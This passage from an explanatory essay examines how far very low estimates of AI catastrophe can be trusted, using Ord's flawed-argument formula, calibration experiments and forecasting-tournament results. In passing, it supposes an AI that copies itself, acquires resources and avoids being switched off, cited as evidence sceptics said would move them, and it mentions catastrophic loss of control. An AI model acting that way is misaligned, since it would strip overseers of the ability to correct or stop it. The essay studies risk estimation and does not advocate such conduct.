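This is the formula of Ord and colleagues with P(X | not A) set to 1. For an expert with 1 percent doubt about a one-in-a-million claim, x is 0.01 and y is 0.000001, so the bound is 1.0001 percent. With the same doubt about a one-in-a-billion claim, the bound would still be about 1 percent. To bring the bound down to one in 1,000, an expert who claims that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 must be 99.91 percent confident in that claim. To bring it down to one in a million, an expert who claims a rate below one in ten million must be 99.99991 percent confident.

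The bound barely falls if an expert thinks the software may have no faults at all. If the expert gives that a 90 percent chance and keeps the same 1 percent doubt, the bound falls from 1.0001 to 1.00001 percent.

Bishop and colleagues call the bound too conservative to be useful by itself. It assumes that if a one-in-a-million claim is wrong, the system will fail every time. Nobody who doubts such a claim expects that, and a single success rules it out. Even a short run without failures therefore lowers the bound sharply, but no such trial run is possible for a catastrophe that can happen only once.

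An expert can also lower the bound by saying how high the failure rate could be if the claim is false. With 1 percent doubt about a one-in-a-million claim, the bound is about 11 in a million if the failure rate would still be at most one in 1,000. The engineer in the earlier example, who was 99 percent confident in a failure rate below one in a million, did not give this upper limit. But the limit is another elicited judgment, and the expert may be wrong about it too.

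### What remains if the argument fails

When the security writer Bruce Schneier posted the Oxford paper on his blog under the title *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009), a reader replied that a flaw in the safety argument would mean only that nobody had proved the LHC safe, not that it was dangerous. Ord and colleagues agree that P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, is the hardest term to estimate and that we have very little idea what it should be, yet the result depends heavily on it. The table keeps the calculated risk at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000.

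| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

In the bottom row, doubt about the argument does not change the number. Anyone who uses the formula to reach a high number must therefore defend a high value for P(X | not A), and anyone who wants to keep the original number must defend a tiny one. *More LHC Philosophy, This Time with Demons* (2008), a blog post that supports Ord's point, concedes that it is unclear what kind of estimate would be right.

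The total risk also depends on what a sensible person would have believed without the argument. Most people would have thought it very unlikely that a new physics experiment would destroy the Earth, even before they heard about cosmic rays. There is no such agreement about powerful AI. Suppose a developer calculates a one-in-a-billion risk, and two readers both see a 1 percent chance that the calculation is flawed. If the first reader would have put the risk at 1 in 10 without the calculation, that reader's total is about 1 in 1,000. If the second would have put it at one in a million, the total is about 1 in 90 million. They disagree by a factor of roughly 90,000 after reading the same safety argument, and more digits in the calculation would not bring them closer.

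The formula mainly undermines very low estimates of risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the complaint that worrying about tiny probabilities would prohibit almost anything by pointing out that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million has to answer Ord's argument, which isn't needed by someone who already puts it at 10 percent.

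Ord and colleagues consider the same complaint applied to dropping a pencil, since nobody can completely rule out that this will destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for this to happen, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the expected losses cancel. This is a good reason to ignore the risk when deciding whether to drop a pencil, but it doesn't establish what the probability is.

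### Confidence inside and outside an argument

In *Infinite Certainty*, a post on the reasoning forum LessWrong, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a way to make extreme confidence concrete. Someone who is 99.9999 percent sure of a statement implies that they could make a million statements equally open to doubt and make about one mistake. At one statement every 20 seconds, 16 hours a day, this would take about a year. Yudkowsky doubted that people could reach even 99.99 percent confidence in statements such as "53 is a prime number".

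The exercise is useful, but it can mislead. Checking that 53 is prime takes a few seconds, because only 2, 3, 5 and 7 need to be tried as divisors. A person who had to make 10,000 such statements would get tired and eventually call 51 a prime (it is 3 × 17). That mistake would come from fatigue, so it would be little evidence that a careful check of 53 was wrong.

In *When (Not) To Use Probabilities*, Yudkowsky also describes an unresolved conflict between two of his own judgments. A device with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him much more than the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) does. Yet he does not think he could make a million statements as reliable as "the LHC will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once. One commenter suggested that such faint doubts may be noise, since the LHC might be just as likely to save the world through some discovery.

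The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave the distinction its usual name in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010). He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. That is the confidence inside the argument, while the confidence outside it must also allow for a confused modeller, a bug in the program or a staff member who swaps the candidates' names, each of which happens more than once in a billion times.

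Alexander also explains why such mistakes don't cancel out. Without the model, we would give the incumbent about a 50 percent chance, so a flaw in the model moves our estimate back towards 50 percent. By the same reasoning, an argument that we trust 99 percent can lower our estimate of a disaster's probability by at most a factor of a hundred, whatever probability the argument produces. Alexander applies this to commenters who had used cosmic rays to put the risk from the LHC at around 10⁻²².

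His most extreme example is a creationist calculation that puts the chance of a living cell assembling by accident at 1 in 10^4,478,296. The arithmetic may well be right, but evolution doesn't assemble cells by accident, so the number has no bearing on whether God made them.

### Lottery tickets, keys and coins

Some extreme probabilities are nevertheless justified. Ord and colleagues note that nobody could run a lottery if people could not predict probabilities below one in a million. In Alexander's version, a billion people enter a lottery and Bob has one ticket. Our model of the lottery might be wrong because somebody may have fixed the draw, but we have no reason to think they fixed it for Bob. His chance is therefore one in a billion whether the model is right or wrong, which is the case shown in the bottom row of the table.

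This reasoning relies on symmetry between the tickets, and it has limits. Alexander imagines an official who declares everyone a winner and splits the jackpot a billion ways. The chance of that happening is probably above one in a billion, so if a split jackpot counts as winning, it accounts for most of Bob's chance of winning.

Guessing a random key works in much the same way. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so one guess has a chance of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ of being correct. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the program making the keys is broken and produces only 100,000 different keys, all known to the attacker, the chance of a correct guess rises to about 10⁻¹¹. The first figure was too low by a factor of more than 10²⁷, but the corrected chance is still tiny because a guess would probably fail even if the program were broken.

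Mathematicians can also calculate error rates for some tests from a known mechanism. In a standard randomized test for prime numbers, a number that is not prime passes each round at most a quarter of the time, so it passes 84 independent rounds less than once in 10⁵⁰ times. *probability a number is prime* (2010) asks whether such a figure is believable. It is believable as a statement about the mathematics, but not as the chance that a computer's output is wrong, because programming errors and faulty chips are far more common than that.

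*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, an essay by a sceptic about AI catastrophe, uses coin flips to argue against the idea that we should never assign a probability below about 1 percent. The chance of twenty heads in a row is below one in a million, and the chance of forty is below one in a trillion. The essay argues that probabilities in many large systems also approach 0 or 1 as the system grows, and that a vague worry about faulty reasoning should not override strong evidence.

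The essay is right that there is no general 1 percent floor, and the formula doesn't require one. But the coin example depends on fair, independent tosses. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the coin has two heads, the probability of forty heads is about one in a million, which is about a million times higher than for a fair coin. The essay also has much less evidence about AI than about coins, mainly that earlier scientific and industrial revolutions all slowed down before producing anything like superintelligence. By the rule that Littlewood and Strigini applied to successful software projects, ten such cases would leave about a 1 in 12 chance that the next one turns out differently.

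A judgment about AI catastrophe lacks most of what makes these other numbers trustworthy. Nobody can divide the future into a million equally likely outcomes of which only one is bad. For loss of control, there are no large counts of past cases and no agreed mechanism to calculate from. An expert might still have good reasons for saying one in a million. But if there is a 1 percent chance that those reasons are mistaken, the expert needs separate grounds for thinking that the chance of catastrophe in that case would be no more than about 1 in 10,000.

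## What experiments show about people who are almost certain

An expert who puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million is partly judging how far to trust their own reasoning, because nobody can calculate exactly how likely an argument is to be flawed. Since the 1970s psychologists have tested how well people make such judgments, mostly by asking students questions with known answers.

### Wrong at a million to one

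In 1977 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published four experiments on people who are almost sure they are right. In the first, volunteers answered general-knowledge questions and gave the probability that each answer was correct. Only 72 to 83 percent of the answers they called certain were correct, depending on the question format.

Someone who is 99.9 percent sure may round up to 100, so in the other experiments volunteers gave odds, with no upper limit. They saw two causes of death, such as homicide and suicide, picked the one that kills more Americans, and wrote down the odds that they were right. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report in *Facts vs. Fears* that people were reasonably well calibrated up to odds of 3 to 1. Above that, they were far too confident. Answers given at 100 to 1 were right 73 percent of the time instead of 99 percent.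 Accuracy was 81 percent at 1,000 to 1, 87 percent at 10,000 to 1, and 90 percent at a million to one or more, where odds of 9 to 1 would have been about right.

The volunteers gave odds above 50 to 1 on more than half of all answers. About 30 percent of them gave odds that high to the false claim that homicides outnumber suicides.

The researchers then gave a new group a 20-minute lecture on probability, odds and calibration, and a chart for converting odds into probabilities. This helped a little, but the group still gave odds of 50 to 1 or more for about a third of its answers, and only 83 percent of those were correct. In the last experiment, people were just as overconfident about general knowledge, such as whether *Playboy* or *Time* sold more copies in 1970.

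| Questions | Answers at a million to one or more | Correct | Wrong answers (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of death | 157 | 90% | 16 |
| Causes of death, after the lecture | 47 | 96% | 2 |
| General knowledge | 360 | 94% | 22 |

The volunteers got about 40 of these 564 answers wrong. If their stated odds had been accurate, the chance of even one wrong answer would have been at most about 1 in 1,800.

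The volunteers' stated odds still carried some information. In the experiment without the lecture, the error rate fell from 27 percent for answers given at 100 to 1 to 10 percent for those given at a million to one, so a listener would have been right to trust the million-to-one answers more. But the actual odds of being correct were only about three times better, while the stated odds were 10,000 times better.

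To test whether people meant "a million to one" literally or as a figure of speech, the researchers offered a bet on every answer given at 50 to 1 or more. The volunteer would pay a dollar for each wrong answer. For each answer in the bet, the experimenter would draw a chip from a bag of 100 white and 2 red chips, and pay a dollar if it was red. The bet favours anyone whose odds are accurate, but someone who is right only 83 percent of the time would lose about $15 per 100 answers. Most volunteers were eager to play, so they evidently believed in odds of at least 50 to 1. They lost substantial sums, which the researchers returned afterwards. The bet did not test whether they believed in odds of a million to one, because its terms were the same for all odds above 50 to 1.

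### Risks that really are one in a million

The questions about causes of death came from a larger project. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people to estimate how many Americans die each year from 41 causes. Several of these causes are one-in-a-million annual risks. Floods, for example, killed about 205 people a year in a population of 205 million.

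To give people a sense of scale, the researchers told one group that car accidents kill 50,000 Americans a year and another that electrocution kills 1,000. The table shows some of the average estimates (geometric means, which limit the influence of a few huge guesses).

| Cause | Actual yearly risk | Actual deaths | Estimate by group told about cars | Estimate by group told about electrocution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
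| Botulism | 1 in 100 million | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 1 in 2.3 million | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Lightning | 1 in 1.9 million | 107 | 128 | 64 |
| Flood | 1 in a million | 205 | 863 | 627 |
| Asthma | 1 in 109,000 | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Stroke | 1 in 980 | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |

People generally overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. Their estimates also depended on the number they heard first. The group first told the number of deaths from car accidents gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, and its estimate for botulism was more than four times the other group's. The format of a question also affects answers in surveys about human extinction.

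People ranked the causes fairly well overall, with a correlation of about 0.9 between average estimates and actual deaths on a logarithmic scale. But the actual death counts differed by a factor of more than 800,000, and Lichtenstein and colleagues point out that anyone who knows that cancer kills more people than lightning will do well on that measure. People sometimes struggled to tell rare causes apart. Lightning killed 52 times as many people as botulism, but only 37 percent of students picked it as the more common cause of death. For an expert, ranking several very unlikely AI catastrophes is more like comparing lightning with botulism than comparing cancer with lightning.

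The researchers attributed many of these errors to availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They counted the deaths reported in half a year's issues of the local newspaper and found 278 from homicide, 36 from tornadoes and none from diabetes, although diabetes killed twice as many Americans as homicide. Volunteers who heard about the likely causes of the errors and tried to avoid making them did no better.

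The newspaper explanation is open to dispute. Slovic and his co-authors concede that news coverage may reflect public opinion about what is important as well as shape it. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, re-examines the 1978 conclusions and sums up the result in the subtitle "Biased media, but unbiased minds". People could overestimate rare causes even if newspapers were unbiased, because those who are unsure of the figures and stay close to a middling guess will put rare causes too high and common ones too low.

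People overestimated deaths from botulism by a factor of 40 to 200, but in the odds experiments they underestimated the chance that their own million-to-one answers were wrong by a factor of about 100,000. No standard correction therefore applies when an expert says "one in a million". The right correction depends on whether the expert has pictured a frightening event or expressed confidence in a conclusion.

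### Judging a probability and acting on it

In experiments on how people act on small probabilities, researchers state the probability, so participants don't have to judge it. Most people prefer a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $5,000 to a certain $5, although both are worth the same on average. Most also prefer a certain loss of $5 to a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $5,000, which is why they buy insurance.

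Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to explain such choices, replaces each probability with a decision weight. In its best-known version, a 1 percent chance of a gain counts as if it were about 5.5 percent. The pattern is less stable for much smaller probabilities, because people sometimes ignore them.

A regulator might therefore believe, correctly, that a risk is one in a million and still spend far more or far less on it than its expected loss justifies. Better calibration wouldn't change that. Inferring people's beliefs from their behaviour is also a mistake. Yudkowsky notes in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* that people turn down heavily subsidized flood insurance. They may underestimate the probability of a flood, or they may know it and not care, and we can't tell which from the refusal alone.

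### Problems that nobody listed

Judging an argument also depends on noticing what it leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested this in a 1978 study, reprinted in *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012). A fault tree is a branching diagram of the ways something can go wrong, which engineers use to calculate the probability of an accident. The study used a fault tree showing why a car might fail to start.

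Students who saw the full tree had six named types of problem, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh branch for all other problems. They assigned 7.8 percent of failures to the seventh branch. Other students saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. To match the first group, they should have assigned 46.8 percent to "all other problems". Slovic and colleagues report that these students only doubled the first group's figure and divided the remaining 30 or so percentage points among the problems they could see.

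Professional mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought that cars were less likely to fail to start. Fischhoff and colleagues found that even when nothing was missing, splitting one branch into two made that type of problem seem more important.

Expertise helps somewhat. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of shortened fault trees, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they still did not adjust fully for what was missing. Everyone in these experiments could have thought of a faulty ignition, but someone assessing a new AI system may face failures that nobody has seen before, and it is probably harder to notice when those are left out.

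Yudkowsky cites research showing that people also overestimate the chance that several likely things will all happen, which is a problem for safety arguments with many steps. If a system is safe only when seven safeguards all work, and each independently works 90 percent of the time, the chance that all seven work is about 48 percent. A detailed account of the seven safeguards may still sound more reassuring than a vague one.

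### Were the questions unfair?

Critics of overconfidence research have argued that much of the overconfidence it finds comes from trick questions. If experimenters choose questions because many people get them wrong, even someone who judges their own knowledge well in daily life will look overconfident. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) had already warned about this in *Calibration of Probabilities*, giving the example of asking whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia.

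Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, tested the objection on 80 German students. The researchers drew 25 West German cities at random from the 65 with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked the students which city was larger in each of the 300 pairs. The students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study.

On the general-knowledge questions, the students were 66.7 percent confident on average and right 52.9 percent of the time. On the city questions, their average confidence was 70.8 percent and their accuracy was 71.7 percent, so they were not overconfident. To check whether the city questions were simply easier, Gigerenzer and colleagues picked out 50 that were as hard as the general-knowledge ones, and overconfidence returned. This suggests that the topic didn't cause the difference, but it doesn't fully separate difficulty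 from selection, because choosing hard questions is itself a way of selecting them.

The improvement was smaller for answers the students were sure of. When they claimed 100 percent confidence, they were right 90.8 percent of the time about the random city pairs, compared with 72.4 percent for the general-knowledge questions. Random selection cut the error rate among these "certain" answers by about two thirds, but it was still more than 9 percent. A warning about overconfidence had no effect on confidence, and offering 20 marks or a bottle of champagne for the best performance slightly increased it.

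At the end, the students estimated what share of their "100 percent" answers were correct. Their average estimate was 93 percent, and the true figure was 88.8 percent. They had marked thousands of answers as certain, yet they expected about one in 14 of them to be wrong. Many of the students evidently used "100 percent" to mean something like "I have no particular doubt about this one".

The researchers also chose the causes-of-death pairs to cover a wide range of frequencies, rather than at random, and many people made the same mistake on some pairs, such as homicide versus suicide. The exact error rate of 10 percent at stated odds of a million to one therefore depends on the questions. Fairer questions would probably lower it, but it would have to fall by a factor of 100,000 to match the stated odds.

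### Slips on the scale

Another objection is that random error alone can make people look overconfident. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) showed that this can happen even if people's underlying judgments are perfectly calibrated. Suppose someone's private confidence is accurate, but the number they write down is sometimes a bit too high or too low. Some answers that deserve 90 percent will be marked 100. No answer deserves more than 100 percent, so no answers marked too low can end up at 100 to offset these. The answers marked "certain" will therefore be wrong too often.

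Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, reviewed the experiments with this problem in mind. They concluded that studies using general-knowledge questions offered very little support for a built-in bias towards overconfidence. A model that included random errors closely matched almost 40,000 responses from their own laboratory. The argument was not over, as *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000), a critique of Erev and colleagues in the same journal, shows. Yudkowsky later remarked of such experiments that the obvious alternatives had been tried and the results had proved robust. Given how far the argument had gone by 2000, his remark was too sweeping for this experiment.

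Suppose that most of the million-to-one answers deserved those odds, and that the rest were slips, answers that the volunteers privately rated at 3 to 1 and that would be wrong a quarter of the time. Slips would then have to make up 40 percent of the million-to-one answers to produce an overall error rate of 10 percent. That is a large share, so misleading questions and confidence that only meant "I don't really doubt it" probably account for many of the other errors.

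This defence is little help to someone who has to use the number, because a mistake misleads them whether the engineer made it in reasoning or in writing down the answer. If even one in 1,000 of the engineer's million-to-one answers should have been 3 to 1, the error rate is already about 250 in a million.

### Forecasters who learn from their mistakes

The best evidence that people can be well calibrated comes from weather forecasters. The 1976 review by Lichtenstein and colleagues found them quite well calibrated, unlike most other groups. Forecasters had been giving probabilities every day for years and could see the next day whether it had rained. The reviewers thought this practice might explain the forecasters' skill, but could not rule out training, special instructions or something about the weather itself.

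*Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits* (Strigini, 1996) sets out what experts need in order to learn to judge probabilities well. They must see many cases that fairly represent the ones they will judge, find out the correct answers, and have evidence that helps predict them. Rain forecasts meet these conditions, but one-in-a-million forecasts do not. A forecaster who correctly gave an event a one-in-a-million chance every day would wait about 2,700 years on average for it to happen.

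Experts who rarely get such feedback have done much worse. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range with a 50 percent chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed it. If the engineers had been calibrated and their errors independent, all seven would miss less than once in 100 tests. But they were judging the same embankment, so they could all have missed because of one shared mistake.

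Other groups asked people for ranges with a 98 percent chance of containing the true value, but the value fell outside those ranges 20 to 50 percent of the time instead of 2 percent. Strigini adds that physicists have repeatedly corrected their best values for physical constants by more than their stated margins of error. In one experiment, software engineers believed they found more bugs by testing programs than by reading the code, although the records showed the opposite. They could have checked this against their own results at any time.

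### From trivia to AI systems

Unlike a student answering a question in an experiment, an engineer judging whether an AI system is safe can spend weeks on the question, run tests and ask colleagues to look for mistakes. Gigerenzer and colleagues limit their theory to immediate reactions, not conclusions reached after long thought. So the fact that students' million-to-one claims about causes of death were wrong 10 percent of the time does not show that engineers' million-to-one claims about AI are wrong as often.

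Strigini suggests a more modest use for these experiments, as counterexamples to the idea that intuitive judgments of probability generally deserve trust, so that anyone relying on such a judgment needs specific reasons to trust that expert on that problem. AI engineers may well have good reasons when they predict common failures, such as how often a model gets a certain type of question wrong, because they can check thousands of results. They have no comparable experience of rare catastrophes, and new models keep replacing the ones they have learned about.

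Strigini argues that we can trust an engineer's intuition that a product fails less than once in a billion hours only if we know that the engineer has seen similar products achieve that rate. He finds it more reasonable to trust an engineer who says that a system will be less reliable than required, since that engineer has probably seen projects fall short before. Pessimists have this advantage when they predict that an AI system will miss an ordinary reliability target, which engineers have often seen happen, but not when they predict a catastrophic loss of control, which neither they nor optimists have observed.

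## What surveys and forecasting tournaments show about tiny risks

Nobody has a record of forecasting AI catastrophes, but some people have a good record of forecasting political and economic events. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls the most accurate of them superforecasters. In 2022, he and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked superforecasters and experts how likely humanity is to die out by 2100.

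### The tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 169 participants debating 59 questions. The 89 superforecasters had earned that title by forecasting questions that resolved within about two years. Of the 80 experts, 32 worked on AI and the rest on pandemics, nuclear weapons, climate change or long-run risks in general. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then joined groups of their own type, and later debated in mixed groups before forecasting again. "Extinction" meant that fewer than about 5,000 people would be left.

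The organizers could not pay anyone for being right about 2100, so for long-run questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. The method assumes that people who think harder get closer to the truth, and that they have no easier way to guess what others will say. If there is little evidence, a participant can score well just by knowing what the others believe.

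The table gives the median forecasts. "Catastrophe" means that at least 10 percent of the world's population dies within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

None of these numbers is extreme, but the superforecasters also gave a median probability of 0.0001 percent, or one in a million, that AI would cause human extinction by 2030. Their two medians for AI imply that the yearly risk is more than 400 times higher after 2030 than before. That could be reasonable if dangerous AI is decades away, but it means the one-in-a-million figure is mostly a forecast of when AI will become dangerous.

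*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, although the institute offered money for persuading others. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons, which suggests that a general sense of how fragile the world is influenced all three. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants kept their views because they looked for evidence that supported those views, and did so more freely when no result would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

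The expert medians don't represent all experts. About 42 percent of the experts, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risks seriously. According to a comment on the institute's announcement, 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. One participant remembered spending 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and then waiting more than a week for feedback.

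### What would change a sceptic's mind

FRI then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the institute's research director, gives figures of 25 and 0.1 percent from an earlier version of these results. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project, and Karger thinks they came to understand each other's arguments. They also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring the two sides closer, but they expected the best one to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

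The sceptics said they would raise their risk estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent if, by 2030, an independent evaluator found an AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. They gave such a finding a 1 percent chance. By Bayes' rule, these figures are consistent if the finding is about ten times as likely in a future that ends in catastrophe as it is overall. Because the sceptics committed in advance to a direction and an amount, this is some evidence that their estimate is sensitive to new information. But the estimate is 1 in 1,000, far larger than one in a million, and people may not react to real evidence as they said they would.

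When the institute asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider range of bad outcomes, the groups' estimates were much closer, at 40 percent for the worried and 30 percent for the sceptics. A sceptic's low estimate for this century therefore doesn't necessarily mean they think AI is safe.

### Five percent or one in 15 million

The tournament's full report, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023), also covers a survey of 912 college graduates. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when they were asked for a percentage, close to the experts' 6 percent. When a follow-up survey asked the same sample to fill in the X in "1 in X", the median fell by a factor of 750,000.

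| Event by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

With eight billion people alive, an answer of 5% for the probability of extinction from any cause corresponds to 400 million expected deaths, and an answer of about 1 in 15 million corresponds to about 530 deaths.

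Besides changing the answer scale, the follow-up showed people ten events with known probabilities. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2) and very unlikely events, such as dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). People asked for a percentage may think mainly of numbers from 1 to 99, while people who have just read these examples may consider odds of one in millions. We can't tell from the survey how much of the drop came from the scale and how much from the examples. The order may also have mattered, since the "1 in X" question came second.

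To separate the effect of the scale from that of the examples, researchers would need four versions of the question, with and without rare examples on each scale. A commenter on the institute's announcement proposed a similar test, in which one group would see the lightning and president examples as percentages (0.0003 and 0.00001 percent). Another group would answer on the "1 in X" scale after seeing only common events, such as a die landing on five.

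The two versions agree better on relative risk. AI accounts for 40 percent of the total extinction risk in the first and 50 percent in the second. This is only weak evidence that people can tell larger risks from smaller ones, since extinction from AI can't be more likely than extinction from any cause. But it fits the older experiments, in which people ranked causes of death much better than they estimated the number of deaths. In those experiments, changing the example that people heard first changed the botulism estimate about fourfold. The effect here was much larger, perhaps because nobody has experience of human extinction.

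The format may also have affected the tournament. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected it to be smaller for experts, who mostly had settled views, and for superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. Both guesses are plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still change an estimate by a factor of 750. The tournament's background material on AI also listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5 percent, so participants had examples they could copy.

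### Learning to ask

Karger says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the tournament's numbers may be too high or too low.

One reason to suspect that these estimates are too high is that random errors near zero mostly push them up, and *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* notes that averaging does not always remove this bias. Suppose 999 of 1,000 forecasters say one in a million and the last one carelessly says 1 percent. The average is then about 11 in a million, while the median stays at one in a million. This is a good reason to prefer the median, but it does not help if most people avoid tiny numbers.

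Forecasts can also be too high when an event could happen at any time before a deadline. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) examined forecasts from Metaculus, an online forecasting site. Forecasts of events tied to a fixed date, such as an election result, were almost perfectly calibrated, with events given a 25 percent chance happening 23.2 percent of the time. Events that could happen at any time before a deadline happened only 17.1 percent of the time when given the same chance. "Extinction by 2100" is a question of this second type. If the same bias applied, the estimates would be too high by a factor of about 1.5, which is very small compared with a factor of 750,000.

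In 2023 the institute announced plans to study tiny probabilities directly. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written jointly with the institute, writes that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible but take it too seriously when someone asks them about it. The institute planned to check whether good forecasters contradict themselves about very small probabilities, and to test them in simulated worlds where the researchers know the right answer. It was also trying out comparisons, such as asking whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning.

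The simulated worlds could show whether anyone can tell 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 100 million when the evidence is available, but not whether the same person has enough evidence about AI. Comparisons could also bias the forecasts, since the examples in the public survey, which included lightning, may have lowered the answers. According to Morris, some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters can't distinguish two such probabilities, regulators should treat the smaller as if it were the larger. In September 2025 the institute still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts among its future work.

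### The first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, counting separate dates and variants. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

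| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a 2.3 percent chance. Events with that chance should happen about one time in 43, so this result alone doesn't prove that the superforecasters were badly calibrated. The experts gave it a probability 3.7 times as high. If the four results were independent, their ratios would multiply to about 65, but a single burst of progress probably produced all four. The results suggest that the experts understood the pace of AI somewhat better.

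Superforecasters and experts did worse on climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. Over all the resolved questions, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate and that both were much more accurate than educated members of the public.

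Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that always predicts "nothing unusual" will score very well on such questions until one of the events happens, so its good record would be no reason to trust it about extinction.

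The correlations between accuracy on the early questions and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute had hoped to use early accuracy to judge whose long-run estimates to believe, but these results gave it no basis for doing so. Either the optimists or the pessimists may still be more likely to be right, but these 38 questions can't show which. Part of the reason, which Morris had noticed earlier, is that people who disagreed about extinction often gave similar answers to the short-run questions, so the results could not favour either side.

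The short-run results do bear on one part of the long-run estimates. The superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, exists. The experts gave 9 percent. Suppose, for simplicity, that AI can cause extinction by 2030 only if AGI arrives first. The superforecasters' one-in-a-million estimate then breaks down as

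10⁻⁶ = 0.01 (AGI by 2030) × 10⁻⁴ (extinction by 2030 if AGI arrives).

If the superforecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress and should have put the first factor at 9 percent, the product would rise to 9 in a million. Results on benchmarks and Olympiads help test the first factor, but no resolved question tests the second. The superforecasters' estimate of the second factor could therefore be off by a factor of 1,000 without affecting their record.

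### What averaging does to wild guesses

Combining forecasts often makes them more accurate. In the tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat simply extending the trend. One might hope that averaging the judgments of enough experts would also give a good estimate of a tiny risk.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who has long studied expert judgment, argues against this in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (2026). A point forecast is a single best guess with no range around it, such as "40 failures a year". Cooke examined a large set of experts' point forecasts whose true values later became known, and found that the errors had very fat tails, meaning that enormous errors were much more common than under a bell curve.

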